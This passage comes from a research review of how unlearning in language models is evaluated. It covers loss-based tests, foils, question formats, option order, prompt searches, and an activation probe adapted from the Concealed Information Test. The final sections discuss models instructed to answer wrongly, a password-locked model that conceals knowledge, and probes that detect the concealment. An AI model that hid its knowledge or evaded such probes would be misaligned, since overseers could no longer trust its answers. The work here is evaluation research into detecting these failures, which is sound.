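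The division by date is a further weakness because it can inflate the results of a membership test. Duan and colleagues replaced their unseen Wikipedia articles with articles created from August 2023 onwards, while the trained articles still came from the same period as before. For the largest model, the AUC of the neighbourhood method rose from 0.52 to 0.63, and that of a method using a second model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. They did not test DE-COP, which compares each passage with its own paraphrases and so should remove some effects of date. This comparison would not remove any difference between old and new prose in how easily a passage can be told from its paraphrases. Randomly choosing which passages enter the training data, as Wei and colleagues did in *Hubble*, would remove that difference too.

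Which words are hidden may matter as much as how many. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, hid words that were hard for a small model to predict from context and asked larger models to fill them in. They counted a passage as memorised if the model restored at least two of these words. For GPT-4, about 82% of the book passages this test flagged came from older books that were presumably in its training data, compared with 57% for a test that asked the model to continue the passage. As with DE-COP, the unseen passages came from newer books, so the date of the text may have contributed to this result.

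Filling in a blank is a recall test, but the same idea applies to foils. One of the hidden words was *hexagon*, in a sentence where the narrator tells someone "you're basically a hexagon". A model that has never seen the sentence is unlikely to predict *hexagon* and might well assign the replacement a higher probability. The b in the accuracy formula would then be small or negative, so a preference for the original would be better evidence of memory. A foil that replaces two surprising words could therefore be a better test of memory than one that replaces four ordinary words, so a study of the number of substitutions has to keep the kind of word constant.

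### Loss around unlearned text

Most of these methods are for models that have not undergone unlearning. Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson (2025), in *REMIND*, extended the use of neighbours to models that have. They examine how the loss varies across a text's neighbours instead of comparing the text with the neighbours' average.

To make a neighbour, REMIND gives each token in the text a 30% chance of being replaced. The replacement is one of the 20 tokens with the most similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. This choice doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence, so a neighbour can be awkward even if each new token resembles the old one.

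REMIND makes 15 neighbours for each text and computes the model's loss on all of them. It summarises these losses in 14 features, including the loss on the original, the average and spread of the neighbours' losses, and how fast the loss changes with distance from the original. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples then sorts texts into retained, forgotten and holdout (text in neither the retain set nor the forget set).

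Cohen and colleagues report that small changes in wording affect a model's loss less for forgotten texts than for retained and holdout texts. Their method, REMIND, distinguished forgotten texts from the rest with an average AUC of 0.81 using one type of classifier and 0.78 using another. On rephrased texts, the averages were about 0.72 and 0.71. The best of seven baselines, which compares a text's loss with its compressed size, reached 0.64 on the original wording.

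The results varied widely between benchmarks. The table gives the AUC for telling forgotten texts from all others for each type of classifier. MUSE is a benchmark of news articles and books, and SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

| Forgotten text | Model | Unlearning method | Logistic regression | Tree-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Llama-3-8B | RMU | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| WMDP | Llama-3-8B | Four other methods | 0.77–0.98 | 0.86–1.00 |
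| WMDP | Zephyr-7B | SimNPO | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| MUSE news | Llama-2-7B | SimNPO | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| MUSE books | Llama-2-7B | SimNPO | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| TOFU, 10 authors | Llama-2-7B | SimNPO | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| TOFU, 20 authors | Llama-2-7B | SimNPO | 0.79 | 0.75 |

REMIND's performance was close to guessing on the MUSE books and the smaller TOFU task, although Cohen and colleagues describe it as consistently high. Its high scores on WMDP are hard to interpret. WMDP has no holdout set, so Cohen and colleagues used its test set, which may differ from the forgotten documents in format or subject. A classifier could use those differences to separate the two groups without detecting any trace of unlearning. Running the same procedure on the model before unlearning would show how much of the separation comes from the texts themselves.

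The comparison with the baselines also makes REMIND's lead look larger than it is. Several baselines have AUCs well below 0.5, so they would do better with their rankings reversed. The compression baseline, for example, has an average AUC of 0.21 for telling holdout texts from the rest. Reversing its ranking would raise that to 0.79, not far below REMIND's 0.83 and 0.85. REMIND avoids this problem because its classifier learns the right direction for the ranking from labelled examples.

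Even a fair separation of forgotten from holdout texts would not show that the model retains the forgotten content. Unlearning might have flattened the loss around the forgotten texts while erasing their content from the model. The experiments include no model retrained without those texts, so they are better evidence that unlearning leaves a detectable mark than that the model keeps the knowledge. They also show little about how the number of substitutions affects the test, since every result in the table uses the same replacement rate.

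### Unusually high loss

An unusually high loss on a passage may be a sign that a model has unlearned it. Suppose the original model has an average loss of 1.5 on a passage, and a reference model retrained without the passage has a loss of 3.0. Unlearning should raise the loss to about 3.0, but gradient ascent doesn't automatically stop there and might raise it to 5.0. If similar passages that neither model has seen have losses between 2.5 and 3.5, the forgotten passage stands out as clearly as it did before unlearning, but now because its loss is too high.

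The same can happen in a forced choice if unlearning lowers the probability of the trained wording more than that of a near-synonym. If the retrained reference scores 50% on these pairs, an unlearned model that scores 30% has as much information about which sentence it trained on as one that scores 70%. The test should therefore count a difference from the reference in either direction.

A high loss can reveal that a text was in the forget set without revealing much of its content. That alone may be harmful, for example if it shows that a particular person asked for their data to be deleted. But an unlearning method that damages the model's knowledge of biology in general will also raise the loss on every biology text, forgotten or not, so the right comparison is with unseen texts on the same subject.

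REMIND provides limited evidence on this point. In a preliminary analysis, Cohen and colleagues found that unlearning raised the loss on forgotten texts, apparently to no more than the highest loss among the holdout texts. This doesn't rule out a detectable shift, because the forgotten texts could cluster near the top of that range. Loss alone had an average AUC of 0.49 for telling forgotten texts from the rest, but unusually high losses in some models and unusually low losses in others could cancel out in that average.

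### The missing comparison of one-word and multi-word foils

A brief search found no study that compares one-word and multi-word foils on an unlearned language model. Neither Orhan nor Mattern and colleagues studied unlearning, so their results do not settle the question. A direct experiment would test the original, unlearned and retrained models on foils with 1, 2, 4 and 8 replaced words.

An experiment could match the fluency of training sentences and their foils by randomising single words, where *Hubble* randomises whole sentences. The experimenter would write sentences with eight positions, each of which can take either of two interchangeable words with the same number of tokens, such as *began* or *started* and *coast* or *shore*. A coin toss at each position would decide which word goes into the training text. A foil with k replacements would then switch the words at k of those positions.

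As in *Hubble*, a model that has never seen any of the sentences should score 50% on average, and here this is true for any number of replacements. Because each word choice was random, even foils with eight replacements are on average no clumsier than the text the model trained on.

The three models would come from the same starting point. The original model trains on all the sentences, the unlearned model is the original after unlearning half of them, and the retrained model trains without that half. Testing the original shows whether the test can detect memory of the sentences. The sentences should appear in training only a few times, since Orhan's results suggest that accuracy would otherwise be near 100% for every foil. The retrained model provides a check that the randomisation worked, and subtracting its loss differences removes the fluency advantages that remain in individual pairs.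 Using several unlearning methods would show whether the result depends on the method.

The accuracy formula gives a rough idea of the size needed. Suppose that unlearning leaves a faint trace with m = 0.1, and that b = 0, s = 1 and the substitutions are independent:

| Words replaced | Expected accuracy | Pairs needed for a score two standard errors above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | About 630 |
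| 2 | 55.6% | About 320 |
| 4 | 57.9% | About 160 |
| 8 | 61.1% | About 80 |

These figures are optimistic, because real word pairs will differ in fluency and the substitutions in a sentence may be correlated. A study with 2,000 sentences would leave some margin. It should also vary the positions of the replaced words, so that foils with one replacement do not always test the same part of the sentence.

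If multi-word foils reveal knowledge that simpler foils miss, the unlearned and retrained models should score the same when one word is replaced and diverge as more are replaced. If their scores already differ at one word and the standardised gap stays the same, replacing more words reveals nothing further. A score that falls further below 50% with each additional replacement would mean that the unlearning method had suppressed the trained wording at many places in the sentence. If the unlearned and retrained models match at all four levels while the original model passes easily, that would be good evidence that the method removed the model's memory of the wording. It would not show that the model had lost the facts in the sentences, since every foil in this experiment keeps the meaning the same.

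## Multiple-choice and open questions after unlearning

Foils that reword a sentence without changing its meaning can show whether a model retains the original wording. Researchers test whether it still has the fact by asking about it in different ways, such as with open, yes/no or multiple-choice questions.

A fair comparison of multiple-choice and open questions must test the same facts in both formats. It must also correct for lucky guesses and clues in the answer options, which help much less on open questions. Using a model retrained without the forgotten data as a baseline corrects for both guesses and clues.

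Five studies provide most of the evidence, including two not discussed earlier. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct questions with indirect ones, and *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) changed the order of the answer options.

| Study | What varies | Retrained reference | Allowance for guessing | Same facts in each format |
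|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Open, yes/no and five-option questions | No | Compares option probabilities with equal ones | Mostly, but with only 23 true yes/no statements |
| *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* | Chosen letter or written answer | No | No | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | How the evaluator reads off the answer | No | No | Yes |
| Qian and colleagues | Direct or indirect questions | No | No | Yes, but indirect questions need further facts |
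| Khan and colleagues | Order of the options | Yes | Through the reference | Yes |

### Three kinds of question about the same people

Sun and colleagues used ten people from a Wikipedia-based benchmark and made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget two of them at a time. On open questions, the original model's ROUGE-L recall was 0.53. Recall fell to 0.35 with NPO, 0.21 with WHP+ and 0.11 with DF-MCQ. NPO also damaged answers about other people, so the researchers left it out of later tests.

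The score gap between WHP+ and DF-MCQ is partly due to how the two models fail. WHP+ usually gives a wrong answer that shares words with the correct one, such as "Benedetto Varchi was born in New York City". DF-MCQ refused 93% of the questions, and a refusal shares almost no words with the correct answer. Its lower score therefore isn't evidence that DF-MCQ removed more knowledge.

For the yes/no questions, the researchers took the false answers from two sources: the passages that WHP+ had used to confuse the model, and elsewhere. Since the correct reply to a false statement is no, their accuracies convert into the share of yes answers:

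| Model | True statements | False statements from WHP+ training | Other false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 30% | 48% |
| WHP+ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DF-MCQ | 78% | 58% | 66% |

The WHP+ row gives no information about what the model knows, but the probabilities behind its answers might. The model was slightly more certain of its yes when the statement was true. Its average entropy, a measure of uncertainty that reaches 0.69 when yes and no are equally likely, was 0.43 for true statements and 0.46 and 0.48 for false ones. These differences are small and have no error estimates. Still, comparing the probability of yes across statements would be a more sensitive test than counting the answers.

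DF-MCQ's entropies were close to the maximum, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that the knowledge is gone. Yet the model answered yes to true statements 12 to 20 points more often than to false ones. Weak remaining knowledge or clues in the statements could produce this difference. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because with only 23 true statements, the standard error of the 78% yes rate for them is itself about 9 points. When the researchers instead drew the false answers from DF-MCQ's own training questions, the model answered yes to about 75% of those and to 69% of a new set of other false answers. Both rates are closer to its rate for true statements than the earlier ones were.

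On multiple-choice questions, their criterion for successful unlearning is that the model gives all the options nearly equal probability. They measure this with the entropy

H = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of option c. With five options, H is at most ln 5, or 1.61. The original model had an entropy of 0.18, WHP+ 1.10 and DF-MCQ 1.61.

This criterion is stricter than the same paper's definition of unlearning, which requires a model to be as uncertain as one trained without the fact. Clues such as Wattenbach's German name would probably keep the entropy of a model trained that way below 1.61. A model that gives every option equal probability may therefore be too uncertain to match it, just as a model that remembers the fact is too certain.

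DF-MCQ's success is also weak evidence about other formats, because its training aims at this criterion. Its refusals on open questions are somewhat better evidence, but Sun and colleagues had partly selected for them by adjusting the learning rate until the model refused to write a passage about the person. The yes/no questions were the only format they neither trained on nor tuned for.

The choice of false options affects the results for WHP+. Each multiple-choice question included one false answer that WHP+ training had associated with the person. The trained model gave that answer 29% of the probability, compared with 3% in the original model. It could prefer this answer even if it had kept the true fact, in which case its 36.7% accuracy understates what it kept. However, for one pair of people, WHP+ raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The training is unlikely to have taught the model true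 facts about them, so if the increase is not due to chance, something other than the amount of knowledge must affect the score.

### Broken models and models that forgot

A model can score about 25% on a four-option test for different reasons. It may have lost the facts and be guessing sensibly, or it may pick D whatever the question. It may also produce gibberish, in which case the evaluator is comparing the probabilities of four letters that the model is very unlikely to write. If D has a probability of 0.0003 and each of the other letters has 0.0002, the evaluator records D as the model's answer.

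*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* includes an example of the last case. Its researchers applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove the biology knowledge tested by WMDP. They scored both the letter each model chose and an answer it wrote. A separate language model counted a written answer as correct if it implied the true one. On one question, whose answer was B, the models treated with NPO and RMU both chose D. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeated the string "@nate", while the RMU model wrote a partly grammatical but meaningless sentence.

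The similarity in multiple-choice scores extends to the whole test:

| Model and method | WMDP, chosen letter | WMDP, written answer | General knowledge, chosen letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 28% | 2% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 27% | 16% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, NPO | 36% | 28% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, RMU | 32% | 34% | 76% |

The researchers found that NPO had lowered the Llama models' next-token scores for all four answer letters to similar values, well below the scores of the meaningless tokens that the models actually produced. RMU had left the overall pattern of scores closer to the original but changed how the letters ranked.

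NPO scores 2% on the written answers, far below the original model's 70%, but this doesn't necessarily measure forgetting, because a model that writes gibberish also scores zero. The written test doesn't seem to be a pure recall test either. In the paper's example, the original model's written answer begins with "B.", which suggests that the options were still in the prompt. If they were, a coherent model that knew none of the answers could copy an option at random and be right about a quarter of the time. NPO's 2% and RMU's 16% are both below that, which suggests that both models lost some of their ability to answer questions on the subject.

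Among the other methods, the gradient-based ones scored 0% to 3% on written answers. ELM, which trains the model to respond as a novice in the subject would, had the highest score after unlearning, at 38%. Without a retrained reference, we can't tell how much of that 38% is residual knowledge.

An evaluator can turn a multiple-choice question into a recall question by deleting only the options, as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) does for WMDP. The two versions then differ only in format. This works less well for questions such as "Which of the following is true?", which make no sense without their options.

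Questions on other subjects can help identify a broken model, but only if the model has to write its answers. On Qwen2.5-14B, the model unlearned with NPO had nearly the same multiple-choice score in general knowledge as the one unlearned with RMU. However, it solved none of a set of school mathematics problems, while the RMU model solved 90%. An evaluator who used only multiple-choice questions to measure both forgetting and side effects would have missed the damage.

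*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) adds a fifth option, "I don't know", and one version of the prompt tells the model to choose it unless it is confident. A model that had forgotten the facts but still followed instructions should choose this option, while a broken model would probably choose it no more often than any other. The extra option also makes the test less sensitive, because a model with a weak trace of the facts can choose it, when a forced choice might have revealed a preference for the right answer.

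### The order of the options

Rotating the options exposes models that always pick the same letter, as well as models that have memorized the letter of the correct answer instead of its content.

Khan and colleagues studied this in models that answer questions about images. For each model and benchmark, they used 1,000 questions, 100 to forget and 900 to retain. They fine-tuned the original model on all 1,000 questions and the reference model on only the 900 to retain. They then produced 234 unlearned models using six methods at three learning rates.

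Comparing an unlearned model's accuracy with chance can be misleading. On MMBench, a set of general questions about images, the original LLaVA model answered 99% of the forget questions correctly and the reference answered 81%. The reference had never trained on these questions, but it could answer most of them from the image and general knowledge. An unlearned model that scored 25% would therefore be further from the reference than the original model is. Strong updates often lowered accuracy well below the reference's. In 64 of the 234 models, accuracy on the retained questions fell below 70%. Their accuracy on the forget questions averaged 30% to 42%, depending on the model and benchmark, which would look like nearly complete forgetting if compared with chance.

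When Khan and colleagues rotated the options, the 18-point gap between LLaVA's original and reference versions on MMBench shrank to 5 points. The original model's accuracy dropped to 88%, while the reference model's did not change. Most of what looked like knowledge of the forget questions therefore depended on the order in which the model had seen the options. Larger gaps remained elsewhere. For LLaVA on a science benchmark and for a similar model on both benchmarks, gaps of 18 to 21 points shrank to between 7 and 11. For a model based on Qwen, an 18-point gap shrank only to 15.

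They also checked whether the unlearned models retained knowledge that the original order did not reveal. To do this, they counted the questions that a model answered wrongly in the original order but correctly in every other order tested.

| Model and benchmark | Unlearned models | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, MMBench | 13% | 26% |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 23% | 17% |
| BakLLaVA, MMBench | 16% | 10% |
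| BakLLaVA, ScienceQA | 26% | 26% |
| Qwen-based, MMBench | 4% | 0% |
| LLaVA trained on shuffled options, MMBench | 9% | 7% |
| LLaVA trained on shuffled options, ScienceQA | 25% | 6% |

In the first five rows, the unlearned models recovered answers about as often as the reference did, so Khan and colleagues found no sign of hidden knowledge. This counts against the view that unlearned models generally keep what they seem to have lost. But the LLaVA and BakLLaVA models had learned little besides the order of the options, so they had little knowledge of the content that could remain after unlearning.

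The last two rows come from an experiment designed to fix this. Khan and colleagues trained LLaVA on several rotations of every question, which forced it to learn the content of the answer. The original model then kept a 14-point advantage over the reference even when the options were in reverse order, an order it had never seen in training. After unlearning, the models recovered 25% of their wrong answers on ScienceQA, compared with 6% for the reference. The researchers conclude that unlearning can suppress an answer in its original format without removing it.

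The 6% figure is imprecise, which weakens its comparison with 25%. The reference answered 82 of the 100 forget questions correctly, so its 6% is one of the remaining 18. A 95% confidence interval for one success in 18 extends to about 27%, so it includes 25%.

The two percentages also cover different questions. The reference misses the questions that its general knowledge can't answer, and an unlearned model may miss many easier ones as well. If the unlearned model misses 50 of the 100, the reference answers at least 32 of those correctly. The unlearned model could then recover a quarter of its 50 errors with no more knowledge than the reference has. The experiment shows that a wrong answer in one layout doesn't mean that the model can't answer the question. To show residual knowledge, the evaluator would have to take only the questions that the reference gets wrong and check whether unlearned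 models answer more of them correctly in the new orders. The same bias should have raised the recovery rates in the first five rows, so the lack of a consistent difference there is more convincing.

### Indirect questions

Qian and colleagues changed the question itself, rather than its layout, by asking about facts indirectly. Their direct, or single-hop, questions ask for one fact, such as the country of which Louis Joseph was a citizen (France). A multi-hop question relies on the same fact without stating it and combines it with another, for example by asking on which continent he held citizenship.

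Chains like this are one of six types of multi-hop question. In the others, the model must apply a general rule to a case, transfer a property to someone known by another name, find what several things have in common, eliminate all but one candidate, or reason backwards from a false consequence. The researchers built the questions from Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books with the help of a language model, and used other language models to filter out faulty ones.

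They measured forget quality relative to the original model:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before unlearning)

A value of 1, or 100%, means that the unlearned model got everything wrong, and a negative value means that its accuracy rose.

The results depended heavily on the unlearning method. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NPO had a forget quality of 72% for direct questions but only 31% for elimination questions, while RMU had 22% for direct questions and 81% for elimination questions. The results table allows 108 comparisons between direct questions and a type of multi-hop question, across six methods and three models. In 62 of them, forget quality was lower for the multi-hop questions, which means those questions revealed more remaining knowledge. An evaluator who used only direct questions would have missed some large differences.

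The pattern was clearer when Qian and colleagues used three recovery procedures to try to bring suppressed answers back. A larger share of answers returned for multi-hop questions than for direct questions in 40 of 54 comparisons, although the difference was usually less than 10 percentage points. Two comparisons were tied, and direct questions had the higher share in the other 12. Five of those 12 involved one method, which shifts the model's attention away from important words.

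Guessing could explain part of this. There are far fewer continents than countries, and an elimination question narrows the choice further. Suppose the original model answers 90% of both kinds of question correctly, and unlearning removes the fact completely. If the model can still guess the continent 40% of the time and the country 2% of the time, forget quality is 56% for continents and 98% for countries. The lower figure would look like leaked knowledge even though none remained. A guessable answer is also more likely to return by chance when the model tries again. Comparing the model with a retrained reference would reveal the effect of guessing, because the reference could guess the continent too.

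Multi-hop questions can also underestimate what a model still knows, because unlearning can harm its reasoning so that it fails even though it kept the fact. Some models' accuracy rose after unlearning. On questions that apply a general rule, the attention-shifting method had a forget quality of −55%, which means that the Llama model answered 55% more questions correctly than before. Unlearning cannot have taught it the facts, so it presumably changed how readily the model answers or how it reasons.

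*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, counting a fact as forgotten only if none of several questions reveals it. Each fact has a direct question, such as how many seconds after liftoff the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, and a reverse question, such as which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. Other questions ask about the fact indirectly. The extra questions make the test more sensitive, but each one is another chance to guess correctly. A model that guesses each of three questions correctly 10% of the time, independently, will get at least one right for about 27% of the facts. Reverse questions can be much easier to guess than that, as in the Challenger example, because only two shuttles ever broke apart in flight.

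### Changes of wording and language

If unlearning suppresses the answers to particular questions instead of the facts behind them, rewording the questions should restore the answers. The evidence is mixed. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on new questions about the same claims. Of the formats tested, multiple-choice questions revealed the most retained knowledge. One passage in the paper lists fill-in-the-blank questions among the formats least affected by unlearning, but another describes them as the most affected.

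*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), a benchmark in several languages, offers contrary evidence, reporting that the original wording of its questions captures forgetting reasonably well. Rewording had a larger effect on questions about knowledge the model was supposed to keep, changing scores by up to 20.7 points. Some of what looks like forgetting in other studies may therefore be ordinary sensitivity to wording. To check this, evaluators need to reword the questions about retained knowledge as well.

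Whether a model passes a forgetting test can depend on the language or script of the questions, even when their meaning is the same. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned TOFU facts in English passed the benchmark's forgetting criterion in English, Spanish, Italian, and Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, but failed it in Hindi written in Devanagari. An evaluator who tested only one of the Hindi versions would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

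An unusual format can make a test harder and less sensitive to the knowledge that remains after unlearning. When *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* required the model to reply in a different language from the question, the average overlap with the forgotten answers fell from 0.066 to 0.024 in one setting. Scores on the knowledge the model was meant to retain also fell, so the difficulty of the task explains at least part of the drop.

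### Tests that supply information

Every multiple-choice question contains its own answer, which is harmless if a retrained reference model gets the same options. A more serious objection is that some tests put information about the forget set into the model and then count it as knowledge that unlearning failed to remove. Feng and colleagues raise this objection to tests that fine-tune the unlearned model and to tests that search for a prompt to make it answer.

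In the second kind, a program searches for a string of about 100 tokens that, when placed before any question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. In earlier work, such a string raised a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits of information, and that the answers to 55% of nearly 1,300 four-option questions take up about 1,430 bits. The string could therefore contain the answers that it appears to draw out of the model.

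Their estimate of how much information the string would need is, if anything, too high. Guessing gets 25% right without any information, and by a standard result in information theory, about 380 bits would be enough in principle to reach 55%. But this shows only that the string is long enough to encode the answers. The search used fewer than ten four-option questions, whose answers carry less than 20 bits in total. Any information about the remaining questions must have come from elsewhere, possibly from the original model, because the search also favours strings that bring the unlearned model's internal activations closer to the original's.

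To demonstrate the problem, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the biology questions until it had memorised them. They used seven of the questions to find a string that worked on this model, then tested the version without this training with the string before each question. That version's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried over information about the answers. It may also have helped a small model use what it already knew or handle the multiple-choice format. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but either would make it unsafe to treat a rise in accuracy after a prompt search as proof of failed unlearning.

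The gain from the string also depended on how the evaluator obtained the answer. An unlearned model given such a string scored 53.9% when the evaluator took the most probable letter as the answer, but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. If the string had restored the facts themselves, it should have helped in both cases.

Feng and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they compared three criteria on the first 100 questions from each WMDP subject. They searched for the shortest added text that made the model answer correctly, and counted a success if that text was short enough.

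| What counts as the right answer | Result compared with the original model |
|---|---|
| The correct letter is more probable than the other three | Slightly fewer successes after both RMU and NPO |
| The correct letter is more probable than any other token | Far fewer successes after both |
| The model writes the correct answer | Fewer after RMU in biology and cybersecurity, but often more after NPO |

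The first two criteria can give different results for the same reply. If a model gives the correct letter a probability of 2%, each of the other letters 1% and everything else 95%, it meets the first criterion but may well fail the second. It ranks the right option above the others, but unlearning has made it unlikely to name any option. The first criterion is more sensitive, but the second is closer to what a user would see.

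They recommend that evaluators report results for every format and state how much information a test could have added. A direct check would be to give the same help to a reference model retrained without the knowledge. If a string found for the unlearned model raises the reference's accuracy by as much, the gain is not evidence of residual knowledge. The string may not transfer well between models, so the evaluator should also run a separate search on the reference, with the same number of questions and the same limit on string length. This comparison is practical for TOFU but much harder for WMDP, which lacks such a reference.

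## Recognition read from a model's internal activations

Letter choices, written answers and losses are all outputs, and an unlearning method can change a model's outputs without removing the knowledge behind them. An internal readout instead measures the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes a text. One of the main readouts for language models is adapted from a method that forensic psychologists use with suspects who deny knowing anything about a crime.

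### The Concealed Information Test

The Concealed Information Test is a multiple-choice recognition test for people who may be hiding what they know. The examiner shows the suspect one true detail of the crime among several neutral ones and records bodily responses such as sweating, breathing and heart rate. *Face and Voice as Social Stimuli Enhance Differential Physiological Responding* describes an example in which an envelope is stolen from an office. The suspect sees pictures of a pencil sharpener, an envelope, a highlighter, a stapler and a roll of tape, and only someone who knows about the theft should respond more strongly to the envelope.

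Ben-Shakhar (2012) explains in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* that the test detects knowledge, not lying. People show a stronger orienting response, a reflex of attention, to things that are significant to them. An innocent person has no reason to respond more to the envelope than to the stapler, so the design limits the risk of a false accusation. On a test of five questions with five options each, an innocent person would respond most strongly to the true detail on every question by chance only once in 3,125 tests.

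In an experiment published in 1959, David Lykken had volunteers commit mock crimes. The test detected 88% of the guilty participants and classified none of the innocent ones as guilty. In two studies of real Israeli police cases, however, it wrongly classified 2% and 5% of innocent suspects as guilty and missed 42% and 20% of the guilty. The police had asked only two or so questions per suspect, and Ben-Shakhar reports that tests with at least six questions work better in the laboratory. A weak response is therefore poor evidence that a suspect knows nothing, especially after a short test.

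The result also depends on what the examiner measures, because two responses to the same memory can differ in sensitivity. In *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test* (Gamer and Berti, 2012), how deeply people had processed the details of a mock crime affected their skin responses more than their P300, a component of the brain's electrical response.

Recognition also doesn't reveal where a memory came from. An innocent suspect may have read about the crime in a newspaper. *It's a match!?* (Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues, 2019) discusses a remedy, which is to ask about details more specific than those the press reported. If the press reported only that the culprit escaped in a car, the test can ask whether it was a Citroën, an Opel or a Volkswagen. But the culprit may have forgotten the make, so the harder question may miss guilty people too. Similarly, a language model may recognize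 an answer because it can work it out from general knowledge.

### The Probe of Internal Recognition

Dingeto adapted the test to language models as the Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR). The model reads a question with its answer options, and PIR takes the activations of one layer at the last token of each option. Each option thus yields a vector x, a long list of numbers. For questions that the model can answer, PIR subtracts the average vector of the wrong options from the vector of the correct one. It then averages these differences over all N known questions to obtain a "recognition direction" w:

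w = (1/N) · Σ (x_correct − average of x_wrong)

For a new question, PIR projects each option j onto this direction by computing

score(j) = x_j · w

and takes the option with the highest score as the one the model recognises.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers and w was (2, −0.5). An option with the vector (3, 2) would score 2 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 5, while one with the vector (1, 2) would score 1, so PIR would choose the first.

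The direction seems to mark whichever option the model treats as correct, and it contains no facts about biology or any other subject. Ten known questions were enough to find a direction that picked the correct option 82% of the time, and a direction fitted on WMDP questions worked almost as well on general knowledge as one fitted on general knowledge. The evidence of knowledge is therefore which option scores highest.

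Measured recognition depends heavily on which layer and token are read. In gemma-2-9b, it reached 0.85 around the middle of the network, but near the output it was close to the level for unknown questions. Reading the first token of each option instead of the last lowered it from 0.85 to 0.53. Dingeto chose the layer by cross-validation, so no question's PIR score came from a direction fitted on that question.

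Dingeto's baseline is PIR's accuracy on unknown items, meaning questions that the model does not answer correctly under every order of the options. When Dingeto instructed eight models to answer wrongly, PIR still found the right answer to 70% to 87% of the questions they knew, against a baseline of 28% to 40%. A probe might achieve this by detecting which answer the model is about to give and avoiding it, so Dingeto fitted the direction while the model answered honestly and tested it while the model answered wrongly. Under this check, a simpler two-option probe that had scored 98.5% fell to chance, but PIR did not.

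Activations do not always reveal much more than the output. Dingeto tested whether a detector could distinguish questions where a model was hiding its knowledge from questions it could not answer. On a model that answered correctly only when given a password, PIR's signal had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.85 for a detector that used output probabilities. That model gave its wrong answers with low confidence, which helped the output detector. In a separate test on gemma-2-9b, the output detector's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the wrong answers became more confident, while PIR's stayed near 0.95.

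### Recognition after unlearning

Unlearning lowered recognition sharply in all three models that Dingeto tested. The table shows the share of questions on which PIR chose the correct option.

| Model | Unlearning method | Before | After | 95% interval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b | RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.30–0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.31–0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.33–0.44 |
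| zephyr-7b | RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| zephyr-7b | NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.44–0.58 |

The unknown-item baseline was 0.35 for both gemma-2-9b and Qwen2.5-7B, so recognition in these models fell to about the level for questions they had never been able to answer. In zephyr-7b, it fell only partway. Dingeto concludes that PIR can distinguish a model that suppresses an answer from one that has lost it.

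The contrast is clearest in a version of gemma-2-9b trained with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal processing behind unwanted answers. The model answered wrongly in normal use, but PIR identified the correct option 90% of the time. Disrupting a model's processing therefore does not necessarily erase the signal that PIR reads.

The result for gemma-2-9b does not rule out residual knowledge. Before unlearning, recognition was 50 points above the baseline. Afterwards, the upper end of the interval was 14 points above it, so more than a quarter of the original advantage could remain. A stricter analysis gave 0.30 against a baseline of 0.34, which makes it less likely that much knowledge remains, although small traces are hard to exclude.

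A low score can also mean that the readout has failed. Dingeto's first version of PIR recognised the correct option only 38.9% of the time in Gemma-3, which had not undergone unlearning. A few very large activations had outweighed the others, and rescaling them raised the score to 73.5%. The unlearned gemma-2-9b scored almost the same as Gemma-3 did before rescaling, so an evaluator needs to show that the readout can still succeed. Dingeto included a positive control in the gemma-2-9b analysis, which scored 0.75.

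The unknown-item baseline comes from questions that the original model found hard, not from a retrained model. It may therefore be too low for easier questions that a retrained model could answer from general biology. It could also be too high, since a question counts as unknown even if the model gets it right in most option orders. Either error would be small compared with the drop from 0.85 to 0.39, but it matters for the remaining difference of four points.

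RMU works by changing activations, so if it scrambles them where PIR takes its reading, recognition will fall even if the weights still contain the facts. Dingeto accepts that light training can restore some forgotten knowledge, but counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back. Whether one is found depends on how hard the tester searches. One such search found a 100-token string that raised an unlearned model's WMDP accuracy, though whether the gain counts as recovered knowledge is disputed.

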